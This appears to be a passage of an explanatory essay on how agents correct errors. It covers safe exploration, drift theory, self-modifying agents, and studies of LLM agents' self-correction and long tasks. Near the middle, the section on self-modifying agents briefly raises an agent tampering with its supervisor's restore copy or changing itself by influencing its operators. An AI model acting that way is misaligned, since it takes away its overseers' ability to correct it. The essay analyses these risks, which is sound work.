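Moldovan and Abbeel based their method on what careful beginners do. A novice with a radio-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and then lands it. Until the pilot is more skilled, the helicopter stays low enough to land safely if it is shut off. A skier avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift.

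They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever somebody ends the experiment, the agent can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. The agent explores as freely as this allows. It must also have a single plan for returning that works well enough across all the possibilities it considers. Suppose our robot could enter a hall with two exits, one leading home and the other to an open stairwell, but doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but the robot can't rely on finding it, so it shouldn't go in.

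Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This keeps the agent safe, but the agent may turn down some excursions that would also have been safe. In their tests, including some on simulated Martian terrain, the agent explored better than standard methods did, because those methods got stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an algorithm with similar guarantees that needs less computation. It starts from places known to be safe and cautiously adds new ones.

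This protection depends on what the agent believes about its surroundings, and small risks still add up. An agent that makes 100 trips, each with an independent 99% chance of return, has only a 37% chance of returning from all of them. To explore for a long time, it has to require a higher chance of return on each trip or make fewer trips as it learns.

### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an adviser when it isn't confident that its own choice is safe. The adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. It doesn't have to be good at the task. In a world where every action is safe, an adviser that acts at random would qualify.

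The agent keeps a list of possible worlds and drops those that its experience makes very unlikely. If it plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows eightfold and the number of times it has to ask doubles. This means the bound on its regret per step halves, and it asks an eighth as often. The proof covers only finite lists of possible worlds, each with finitely many states.

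Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking an adviser for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the adviser's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, both the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall in safety approach zero.

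The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states. Such an agent never meets the same state twice, so it has to judge whether a new state is similar enough to those it knows, and it asks for help when it isn't. In effect, similarity between states is a regularity that again makes most of the table unnecessary. If the agent needs n dimensions to describe a state, the bound on its regret after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To halve the bound on its average loss per step, the agent has to run 16 times as long with one dimension and about four million times as long with ten.

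Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that its chance of handing over falls to zero and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on ten-by-ten grids in which each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

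All of these results rely on an adviser that knows something the agent doesn't. The adviser doesn't need to know the best action in every situation either, only what to avoid, so the approach is less circular than it sounds. People often know what to avoid even in tasks they perform only moderately well. However, Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may avoid some dangers only because it would never think of the actions that lead to them, and may not recognise those dangers if asked. They also don't guarantee that Mentee is safe when it acts by itself. It could draw a wrong conclusion from what it has seen and enter a trap that the mentor never had to point out.

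### When the fault is in the corrector

So far the agent's way of correcting errors has stayed intact. If an error damages it, every later correction may make things worse. If the walking robot could rewrite its own program and mistakenly made itself overcorrect, it would then use that faulty rule to correct its errors.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) analyses agents that can change themselves in this way. At each step the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step. It earns between zero and one point per step and counts a point t steps ahead as worth γ^t, where γ is a little less than one. Its expected total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

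An earlier result showed that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, because it would never choose to make itself worse. Tětek and colleagues examine four ways an agent can fall short of that ideal. It may sometimes choose an action that isn't the best by its own standards, have a slightly wrong goal, have a slightly wrong picture of the world, or give too little weight to the future.

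Only imperfect choice lets the possible loss grow with time. If the agent's initial policy falls short of the best by at most ε, its expected loss at step t, compared with an agent that never modified itself, can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1),

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The reason is that a loss of d points at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × d at the start. An agent that is allowed an error of ε today can therefore choose a successor that does far more damage later. With γ at 0.99 and ε at one point out of 100, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps, and after about 460 steps the agent could be losing everything. An agent with γ at 0.9 and the same relative error could get there in about 45 steps.

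The other three faults don't grow in this way. An agent that chooses perfectly by its own standards has no reason to become worse by them, so its mistaken goal or belief stays as mistaken as it was. Some of these faults can still cause large losses. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's goal misjudges each step by up to 0.01 points, it loses at most 2 points out of 100. If its predictions of what it will observe next can be wrong by one percentage point at each step, the upper limit on the loss is 99.5 points and the true worst case is at least half of that, even if the agent never changes its own program.

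These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every self-modifying agent will decline. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it from outside. If a supervisor instead restored the original policy every 50 steps, and that policy was again within one point of the best each time, the same formula would limit the possible loss to about 1.6 points out of 100. But the agent must be unable to tamper with the supervisor's copy, and Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent might change itself indirectly, by influencing the people who operate it.

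## When improvements outweigh worsenings

Drift theory makes precise what Nilsson meant by actions that "usually" have their normal effects. *Intuitive Analyses via Drift Theory* (2018) describes it as a collection of theorems that turn the expected gain in one step into an expected time to reach the goal. Researchers developed it mainly for evolutionary algorithms, which search for good solutions by making random changes and keeping those that help, but it applies equally well to a robot that sometimes steps the wrong way.

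### From progress per step to time of arrival

Let X_t be the agent's distance to the goal after t steps, a number that is zero at the goal and never negative. The drift is the expected fall in this distance in one step. Let T be the number of steps the agent needs. The additive drift theorem states that if the drift is at least d everywhere short of the goal, and d is more than zero, then

E[T] ≤ X_0 / d.

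Suppose the robot is 20 paces from its dock on an open floor. Each step takes it one pace nearer with probability 0.6 and one pace further away with probability 0.4. Its drift is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 paces per step, so it needs at most 20/0.2 = 100 steps on average. Here the average is exactly 100, because the drift is 0.2 on every square and no step is longer than one pace.

Lengler (2017) gives a short proof in *Drift Analysis*, which is easiest to follow with an example of 1,000 robots walking to their docks. Their starting distances add up to 20,000 paces. Each step by a robot that is still walking reduces this total by 0.2 paces on average, and robots that have arrived stay put. The total can't fall below zero, so the expected number of steps for all the robots combined is at most 20,000/0.2 = 100,000, or an average of 100 per robot.

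In symbols, the agent is still on its way after t steps with probability P(T > t), and only then does the next step bring any progress. So

E[X_t] − E[X_{t+1}] ≥ d × P(T > t).

When we add these inequalities for all t, the terms on the left cancel except for the starting distance X_0 minus a final distance. The final distance can't be negative, so the left side is at most X_0. On the right, P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … equals E[T], the expected number of steps, because the agent takes another step exactly when it hasn't yet reached the goal. Hence X_0 ≥ d × E[T], which is the theorem.

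The proof uses only the average progress, so the steps can vary in size and depend on one another. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, imagines a lottery winner with a million dollars whose money falls by an average of $10,000 a day. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gambles, wins on some days and bets more after a win. The distance must not go below zero, however. A process that starts at 5 and falls by 2 at each step takes three steps rather than 2.5, because the last step goes past zero.

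The computer scientists He and Yao gave the theorem its modern form in *Drift analysis and average time complexity of evolutionary algorithms* (2001). According to Lengler, they were apparently unaware that Tweedie had proved it in 1976. Mathematicians have rediscovered it many times under several names.

### Frequent improvements are not enough

Suppose that each step has a 90% chance of bringing the robot one pace nearer and a 10% chance of throwing it ten paces back. Its drift is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 paces per step, so it loses ground on average even though most steps improve its position. From 20 paces away it has a 68% chance of ever arriving, because it may get there before the setbacks add up. From 200 paces the chance is 2%, and from 1,000 it is about four in a billion.

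How many errors an agent can afford therefore depends on what each one costs. Ross and colleagues' u, the most that one wrong action can add to the rest of the task, measures this cost. Let the distance be the number of steps that an expert would still need. A right step lowers it by one, and a wrong step raises it by at most u − 1. If the agent errs with probability ε, its drift is at least

(1 − ε) − ε(u − 1) = 1 − εu.

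Improvements are then sure to outweigh worsenings if εu is less than 1. On the open floor u is 2, so an error rate of 0.4 leaves a drift of 0.2, and the robot could be wrong almost half the time and still make progress on average. With setbacks of ten paces u is 11, and even an error rate of 0.1 is too high because εu is then 1.1. The error rate ε covers only the situations the agent actually gets into.

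Errors do the most damage when they wipe out all progress. Kötzing shows that tossing k heads in a row with a fair coin, where a single tail resets the count to zero, takes 2^(k+1) − 2 tosses on average, or about 2.1 million for 20 heads. If each step succeeds with probability p, the formula becomes ((1/p)^k − 1)/(1 − p). The table applies it to an agent that errs in 1% of its steps.

| Steps to the goal | Average steps taken if an error costs one step back | Average steps taken if an error sends the agent back to the start |
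|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 102 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 2.3 million |

The right-hand column expresses LeCun's argument as a waiting time. The time needed by an agent that can only start again grows exponentially with the length of the task, while an agent that can repair its last error needs only 2% more steps than a perfect agent, however long the task is.

### Even odds and worse

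If half the robot's steps are right, its drift is zero and the theorem gives no bound. On an endless floor the robot is certain to arrive, but its expected time is infinite. Half of the walks take fewer than about 880 steps, but 16% of the robots are still walking after 10,000 steps and 1.6% after a million. Each hundredfold increase in time cuts the share still walking to a tenth, so a few very long walks make the average infinite. If only 40% of the robot's steps are right, the probability that it ever arrives is (0.4/0.6)^20, or 0.0003.

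A wall just behind the starting square changes this. If a wrong step there leaves the robot where it is, the average time is 420 steps at even odds and about 50,000 at 0.4. The robot now arrives eventually at any odds above zero, because it is never more than 20 paces from the goal and 20 right steps in a row must come up at some point. In a finite place without traps, bad odds can greatly delay arrival but can't prevent it. At 0.4, the robot needs an average of about 800 steps for a distance of 10 paces, 50,000 for 20 and 166 million for 40.

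The negative drift theorem generalises these figures. Take a stretch of length L on the way to the goal. Suppose that everywhere in it the expected movement is at least some fixed amount away from the goal, and that the chance of a step longer than j falls exponentially as j grows. Then there is a positive number c, which doesn't depend on L, such that for long enough stretches

P(T ≤ e^(cL)) ≤ e^(−cL).

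The agent almost certainly needs exponentially many steps to cross. Kötzing gives a simpler bound for cases where every step is shorter than b and the agent retreats by an average of a per step. The chance of crossing a distance L within s steps is then at most s × e^(−La/(2b²)). For a robot that starts 200 paces from its dock and moves toward it on 40% of its steps, the chance of arriving within a million steps is at most about 0.2%. The bound is loose here, since the robot's chance of ever arriving is 6 × 10^−36, but it also covers processes much less regular than the robot's walk.

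The theorem has to limit long steps in both directions. *Erratum* (Oliveto and Witt, 2012) corrected the authors' earlier version, which had limited only jumps towards the goal. Those jumps need a limit because a few of them can bring the robot home even when its drift points away from the dock. Suppose the robot retreats one pace 99% of the time, and a passer-by carries it to the dock the other 1%. At 20 paces its drift is 0.01 × 20 − 0.99 = −0.79, yet it arrives after 100 steps on average. Long jumps away from the goal can also make the drift misleading. If the robot advances one pace with probability 0.999 and otherwise lands 2,000 paces back, its drift is about −1, but it still has a 98% chance of covering the 20 paces without being sent back.

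### Drift and traps together

Now put a cliff five paces behind the robot's starting square. The walk becomes the gambler's ruin, a problem that Pascal posed to Fermat in 1656, in which a player wins or loses coins until one side has them all. Let p be the chance of a right step, r = (1 − p)/p, and k the robot's distance from the cliff. The average value of r^k stays the same from one step to the next, because

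p × r^(k+1) + (1 − p) × r^(k−1) = r^k.

This value starts at r^5. It ends at r^25 if the robot reaches the dock and at 1 if it falls. If A is the chance of arrival, then r^5 = A × r^25 + (1 − A), which gives

A = (1 − r^5) / (1 − r^25).

At even odds, r is 1 and the formula does not apply, but the average of k itself stays the same, so 5 = 25A.

| Chance of a right step | Open floor: chance of arrival | Open floor: average steps | Wall at the start: average steps | Cliff five paces back: chance of arrival |
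|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 420 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.0003 | infinite | 50,000 | 0.0003 |

Positive drift protects the robot from the cliff by carrying it away from the edge. If each step has a 0.6 chance of being toward the dock, the robot's chance of reaching the dock is 0.33 when it starts one pace from the cliff and 0.98 when it starts ten paces away. A longer walk adds little danger. If the dock were 1,000 paces away instead of 20, a robot starting five paces from the cliff would still have a 0.87 chance of getting there.

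Drift gives much less protection against a trap that can strike anywhere, such as a loose floor tile. If the trap strikes at each step with probability h, the average wait for it is 1/h steps, whatever the robot does. When h is 0.01, the average wait is 100 steps, as long as the average walk, and the robot whose steps are right 60% of the time reaches the dock with probability 0.40. When h is 0.001, that probability is 0.91. Distance now matters a great deal, because doubling it to 40 paces squares both probabilities, to 0.16 and 0.82.

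The drift theorem gives a simple limit on this kind of danger. The chance that the trap strikes before the agent arrives is at most h times the expected number of steps, and so at most

h × X_0 / d.

For the robot, this limit is 0.1 when h is 0.001, close to the true value of 0.09. When h is 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. A builder can make the steps safer or the walk shorter. If 90% of the robot's steps were right, it would need 25 steps on average, and its chance of surviving the more dangerous floor, where h is 0.01, would rise from 0.40 to 0.78.

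### A headwind in one place

The theorem requires positive drift everywhere short of the goal, not just a positive average over the floor. Suppose that 80% of the robot's steps are right except on the last five squares before the dock, where glare from the dock's lamp confuses its sensors and only 20% are right. Averaged over the 20 squares, the drift is (15 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.6)/20 = 0.3. At that rate, the walk would take about 67 steps, but the true average is about 4,560. The robot soon reaches the edge of the glare and then spends nearly all its time there, advancing a little and turning back.

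Kötzing calls this a headwind. A short one does little harm, since a single square of glare raises the average from 33 steps to 43. But as more squares are added, each one eventually multiplies the time by roughly four, and with ten squares, the average is 4.7 million steps.

A builder who tested the robot on randomly chosen squares would find positive drift on most of them and might miss the problem. An average is good enough only if it weights each place by how often the agent is there. One version of the theorem requires only that the drift, averaged over all runs still in progress, is at least d at every step. Imitation can fail in the same way if the learner has strongly negative drift just beside the expert's path.

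### A measure that misleads

Suppose the door on the robot's 20-pace route is shut, but the robot still measures its distance to the dock along that route. As it walks the six paces to the door, the measured distance falls from 20 to 14, while the distance it actually has to walk rises from 28 to 34 paces. It must turn back to reach the dock, but by its measure each step back looks like a loss. If it accepted only steps that reduced the measured distance, it would stand at the door forever. If it had measured along open routes instead, the distance would have risen on the way to the door and fallen steadily during the detour.

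Kötzing gives an even simpler case. From state 2, a process jumps to the goal, state 0, with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves to state 1. From state 1, it reaches the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. The process therefore needs 100 steps on average from state 1 but only two from state 2, although state 1 looks nearer. If the labels are used as distances, the smallest drift is 0.01 and the theorem gives an upper bound of 200 steps from state 2. If state 1 is instead given a distance of 100 and state 2 keeps its distance of 2, the drift is exactly 1 in both states and the theorem gives the correct average of two steps from state 2.

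Those better numbers are the expected remaining times. *A study of drift analysis for estimating computation time of evolutionary algorithms* (He and Yao, 2004) showed that when the expected remaining time is used as the distance, the drift is always exactly 1. Using this to find the expected time would be circular, but Lengler recommends it as a guide. A mathematician can guess the remaining time from each state, use the guess as the distance, and check whether the drift is roughly constant.

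A bad measure can also make a process that is approaching its goal appear to be moving away from it. In one of Lengler's examples, the next distance is equally likely to be any whole number from zero up to a fixed multiple of the present one. If the multiple is 2.5, each step on average increases the distance by a quarter but lowers its logarithm by about 1 − ln 2.5 ≈ 0.08. The process reaches zero in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance.

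The proof uses the right measure, but the agent doesn't need to know it. Nilsson's three-line program never estimates how long the walk will take. If an agent knew the shortest expected time from every situation, it could pick the step leading to the situation with the lowest time, and would again have perfect action knowledge. To correct its errors, it needs only a cue, such as the dock's light, that agrees with the right measure often enough.

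### Fresh errors near the goal

Progress often gets harder as less remains to be done. Take a list of 50 entries, all of them wrong, and an agent that checks one entry at random at each step and corrects it if necessary. With k wrong entries left, the drift is k/50. It is smallest at the very end, when it is 1/50, so the additive theorem allows 50/(1/50) = 2,500 steps. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) warns that relying on the smallest drift can overstate the time considerably. The multiplicative drift theorem does better here. If the drift is at least δ times the distance, and x_min is the smallest distance short of the goal, then

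E[T] ≤ (1 + ln(X_0 / x_min)) / δ.

For the list this is 50 × (1 + ln 50), or about 246 steps, and the true average is 225.

Suppose that after each check there is a 10% chance that a correct entry goes wrong. The drift becomes k/50 − 0.1, which is positive with more than five errors and negative with fewer. In the long run, the list has five errors on average and is completely correct only 0.5% of the time. The agent corrects errors as well as before, but near the goal it finds too few to keep up with the new ones.

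The robot crossing the hall has the same difficulty. Each pace halves its current error, e, but adds a new error of typical size s, so its squared distance from the line falls by ¾e² − s² on average. The robot therefore tends to get closer to the line only when it is more than 1.15s away, and it settles at about that distance. This is Ashby's limit on a regulator driven only by error.

Such an agent still gets close quickly. While a robot is more than 2s off, its squared distance falls by at least half at each pace on average, so by the multiplicative theorem a robot that starts 10s off needs fewer than nine paces on average to come within 2s. Once it is near, negative drift helps keep it there, because to stray far it would have to move a long way against the drift. According to Lengler, researchers have used this to show that ant colony algorithms, which search by imitating ants' scent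 trails, can stay close to a best solution that keeps moving. The remaining error is harmless if the robot only has to stay in the middle of a hall, but not if the list must be free of errors.

### Deadlines

An average time of 100 steps doesn't mean that a battery good for 100 steps is enough. The robot with 60% right steps would run out of power on the way about 40% of the time. With 200 steps it would fail only about 4% of the time. Markov's inequality, which the lecture slides *Computational Complexity in Evolutionary Computation* prove, turns any average time into a guarantee:

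P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[T] / t.

The bound based only on the average guarantees only that at least half the robots arrive within 200 steps. If no step is longer than b, Kötzing's bound on the chance of missing a deadline of t steps is e^(−td²/(8b²)), for t of at least 2X_0/d. That limits the robot's chance of being late to 37% after 200 steps and 0.7% after 1,000. Where the drift is proportional to the distance, a bound is possible without any limit on step size. *The (1 + 1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) states that the chance of taking more than (z + ln(X_0/x_min))/δ steps, rounded up, is at most e^(−z). With z = 3, an agent can correct the list of 50 entries within 346 steps at least 95% of the time, provided that no new errors appear.

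Without such bounds, a single run can take much more or less time than the average. Lengler describes a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets a dollar at a time and loses each bet with probability 1/2 + 1/n. When n is one million, the game lasts 500,000 rounds on average, but at least 70% of gamblers are broke within 27 rounds. In another of his examples, a process starts at distance n from the goal, and at each step it either jumps straight to the goal, with probability 1/n, or stays where it is. Its drift is 1 and it takes n steps on average, but about 14% of runs take more than twice as long.

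A tight deadline can eliminate the benefit of correcting errors. If the robot has only 20 steps for its 20 paces, a single error makes it late, so it succeeds with probability (1 − e)^20, the same as in a task where nothing can be undone. With an error rate of 1%, that is 82%. Two spare steps let the robot repair one error, which raises the probability to 98%.

### Which premises can stand together

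Most premises of the cases for and against correction are compatible because they describe different conditions. The formula (1 − e)^T is correct for an agent that can't undo errors or has no time to. An agent that can undo them may keep its error small and steady, as the walking robot does. The two cases conflict only when they are generalised. Long tasks don't have to fail, since with positive drift the expected time grows only in proportion to the distance. But continued correction doesn't guarantee success, because one loose tile can end a walk that was going well.

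The results on exploration and traps also fit this. Cohen and colleagues' explorers are doomed because they keep taking a fixed risk forever. An agent with a task to finish takes such a risk for only about X_0/d steps, so it can accept a small h that an endless explorer can't. Kosoy's adviser only has to keep the agent out of traps, so it lowers h and doesn't need to raise d.

Damage to the corrector is harder to accommodate because it reduces the drift over time, and the theorem requires the same minimum drift at every step. If the robot's drift began at 0.2 paces and shrank by 2% at each step, its expected progress over all time would total 0.2/0.02 = 10 paces, half of what it needs. The case for correction therefore depends on the ability to correct lasting as long as the task, and Tětek and colleagues' self-modifying agents can't guarantee that.

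A finite agent can therefore reach a goal even though it can't know the best action in every situation. The drift theorem requires only that the agent's expected distance from the goal fall by at least d in every situation it gets into. The robot that reaches its dock in 100 steps takes 40 wrong ones on average, and a three-line rule can sometimes meet the theorem's requirement on a floor of any size.

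## Whether present AI agents notice and repair their errors

Most present AI agents run on a language model. A program gives the model a task and a list of possible actions, such as clicking a link or typing a command. The program carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts it for the next action. The agent thus gets a new observation at every step, which it needs to correct errors. Whether it has positive drift depends on how often it errs, how often it notices and undoes an error, and how many steps each repair takes.

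### Where long runs go wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks that agents could do. They measured length by the fewest actions that could complete the task, so an agent's unnecessary actions didn't count. The tasks involved using websites, running commands in an operating system, querying databases, and moving coloured cubes with a simulated two-armed robot. The agents ran on two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better.

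Success rates fell steeply as the tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. The Claude agent's rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4% over the same lengths.

Another language model then sorted the failed runs by cause into seven groups: missing a change in the surroundings, misunderstanding the instruction, assuming something false, planning badly, neglecting an earlier constraint, running out of memory, and "history error accumulation", in which an early mistake persists and distorts later steps. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other, with a kappa of 0.61.

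| Domain | Runs | Successful | Failures due to planning | Failures due to accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24% | 75% | 0 |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Databases | 84 | 37% | 79% | 0 |
| Robot | 135 | 42% | 95% | 0 |

The 0.1% is one run out of 1,995 failures. It is weak evidence that agents almost never carry an error forward, because the published shares give each failed run only one cause, and the rule Wang and colleagues state for their examples picks the cause nearest to the point where the run went wrong. If an agent makes a bad plan at step 2 and follows it for 40 more steps, the run counts only as a planning error. Yet Wang and colleagues say that early planning errors spread through later actions and become hard to undo. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how many errors the agents could have repaired.

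The paper is also inconsistent about its data. One chart's caption names two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another describes all of the roughly 3,100 runs as failures.

Its examples are more informative about correction. In one, an agent had to count how often the word "error" appeared in each of seven log files. It wrote the counts to a new file, checked whether the file had seven lines, and found eight. It opened the file to see why, but then ran an unrelated command that counted the files in a different directory. The agent noticed that something was wrong but didn't repair it. In another example, an agent was supposed to report the total of a cancelled order. It read the total, $365.42, but opened the video games page instead of reporting it, then kept coming back and leaving until it reached its limit of 60 steps.

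### Errors that breed errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how an uncorrected error affects later steps, using a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 40 and "plant" is −15, the total after both words is 25. Since the model is given every word and number it needs, any failure is a failure of execution.

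All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they didn't write out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Their accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on.

This could have happened just because the text was getting longer. To check, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, the models made more mistakes at that turn. The test counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so these were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. Sinha and colleagues call this effect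 self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long text but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues note that the effect is consistent with earlier findings that a language model's false statements can lead to more false statements.

Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward steers these models toward success rather than toward a likely continuation of the text. The program also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning doesn't refer to their earlier answers.

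These models avoid being influenced by an error without necessarily noticing it. That is enough for a running total, because all the words are still in the text and the model can add them up again, but it would not be enough if the error had deleted a file.

Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and the models' accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more. The task requires only the last total from earlier turns, so the deletion removed nothing the models needed.

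The strongest thinking models could also work through many words in a single reply. GPT-5 could work through 2,176 words and get the final total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its errors were evenly spread, GPT-5 left about one uncorrected error in every 9,750 steps. The final total doesn't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or made more and repaired most of them.

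Sinha and colleagues also used other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests to estimate how often agents kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. Their estimates were about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation). These shares are hundreds of times higher than the share in Wang and colleagues' study, a single run. The tasks and agents differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Sinha and colleagues counted any failure in which earlier mistakes kept doing damage, including some that began with a bad plan. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

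### Asking a model to look again

A more direct test is to show a model its own answer and ask it to reconsider, without any tool, test result or person to show whether the answer was right. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve on reasoning problems this way. Critics objected that some apparent successes depended on information about which answers were wrong.

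Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test with five newer models and found that the result depends on the task. In one task, SAT, the model must find on/off settings for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Such settings can be very hard to find but are easy to check against the formula. Other tasks included difficult reasoning puzzles and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as percentages of all questions.

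| Task | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Puzzles, open answers | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

On SAT, the model corrected nearly three quarters of its errors and made no right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice puzzles, it made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. On Humanity's Last Exam, it abandoned right answers worth 8.5 of its 11 points, though many of those were probably lucky guesses that there was no good reason to keep.

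If a model revised again and again, its successes and failures would eventually balance. On the multiple-choice puzzles, Haiku repairs about 20% of its wrong answers and spoils about 38% of its right ones. At those rates the share of right answers would settle at

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.38) ≈ 34%,

almost exactly where it began. Mistral Large repairs 50% of its wrong SAT answers and spoils only 6% of its right ones, so it would climb from 35% to about 89%. These are extrapolations, because Stav and colleagues tested only one round of revision and the rates could change in later ones.

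The other models show a similar pattern. All five improved on SAT, and none spoiled more than 2.1% of the answers there. On the reasoning puzzles, gains tended to be larger for the kinds of puzzle whose answers two language models judged easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). In Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't detecting errors, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

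More capable models may not be better at repairing their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and reports that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that the errors the stronger model still makes are deeper and harder to fix. The comparison includes GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so it may not hold for current models. Training can help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that a model trained to check its own solutions recovered much more often when it had to continue from partly corrupted reasoning.

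### A vote on every step

A builder can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, instead of asking it to find its own mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

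Their system makes a new request to the model for every move. The model receives a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position it leads to. The system repeats the request until one answer has appeared three more times than any other, then accepts that answer. The model, gpt-4.1-mini, was small and didn't use extended reasoning. About one in 1,000 of its short replies was wrong.

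This voting is another form of the gambler's ruin. Let p be the chance that a reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree. The right answer gains a lead of k before the wrong one does with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 0.999, each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of no wrong moves in 1,048,575 |
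|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly. A lead of three takes slightly more than three valid replies per move on average, so the whole solution needed a little over three million replies. The cost per move grows slowly with the length of the task, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each reply, since the votes must match on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, asking for 10,000 moves at a time would cost about 22,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

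The calculation assumes that errors in different replies are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice, but in the full run some steps were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

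Almost everything about this puzzle suits correction by voting. The position of the disks is all the model needs to know about the past, so each request can leave out the history, along with any earlier errors that might cause new ones. Each step has one right answer, and the system can compare replies exactly. A wrong reply has no effect on the disks unless it wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the model only had to carry them out.

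Few of these conditions hold for an agent on a shopping website. Two good replies may name different links, and several replies may share the same false assumption about the page. If the model's most common plan is bad, voting will select it, and planning errors were the most common cause of failure in Wang and colleagues' runs. Even on the running total, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly. The experiment shows that an unreliable model can complete a very long task if something outside it catches the errors, but not that the model can catch them itself.

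### A constant rate of failure

Another kind of evidence is how success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

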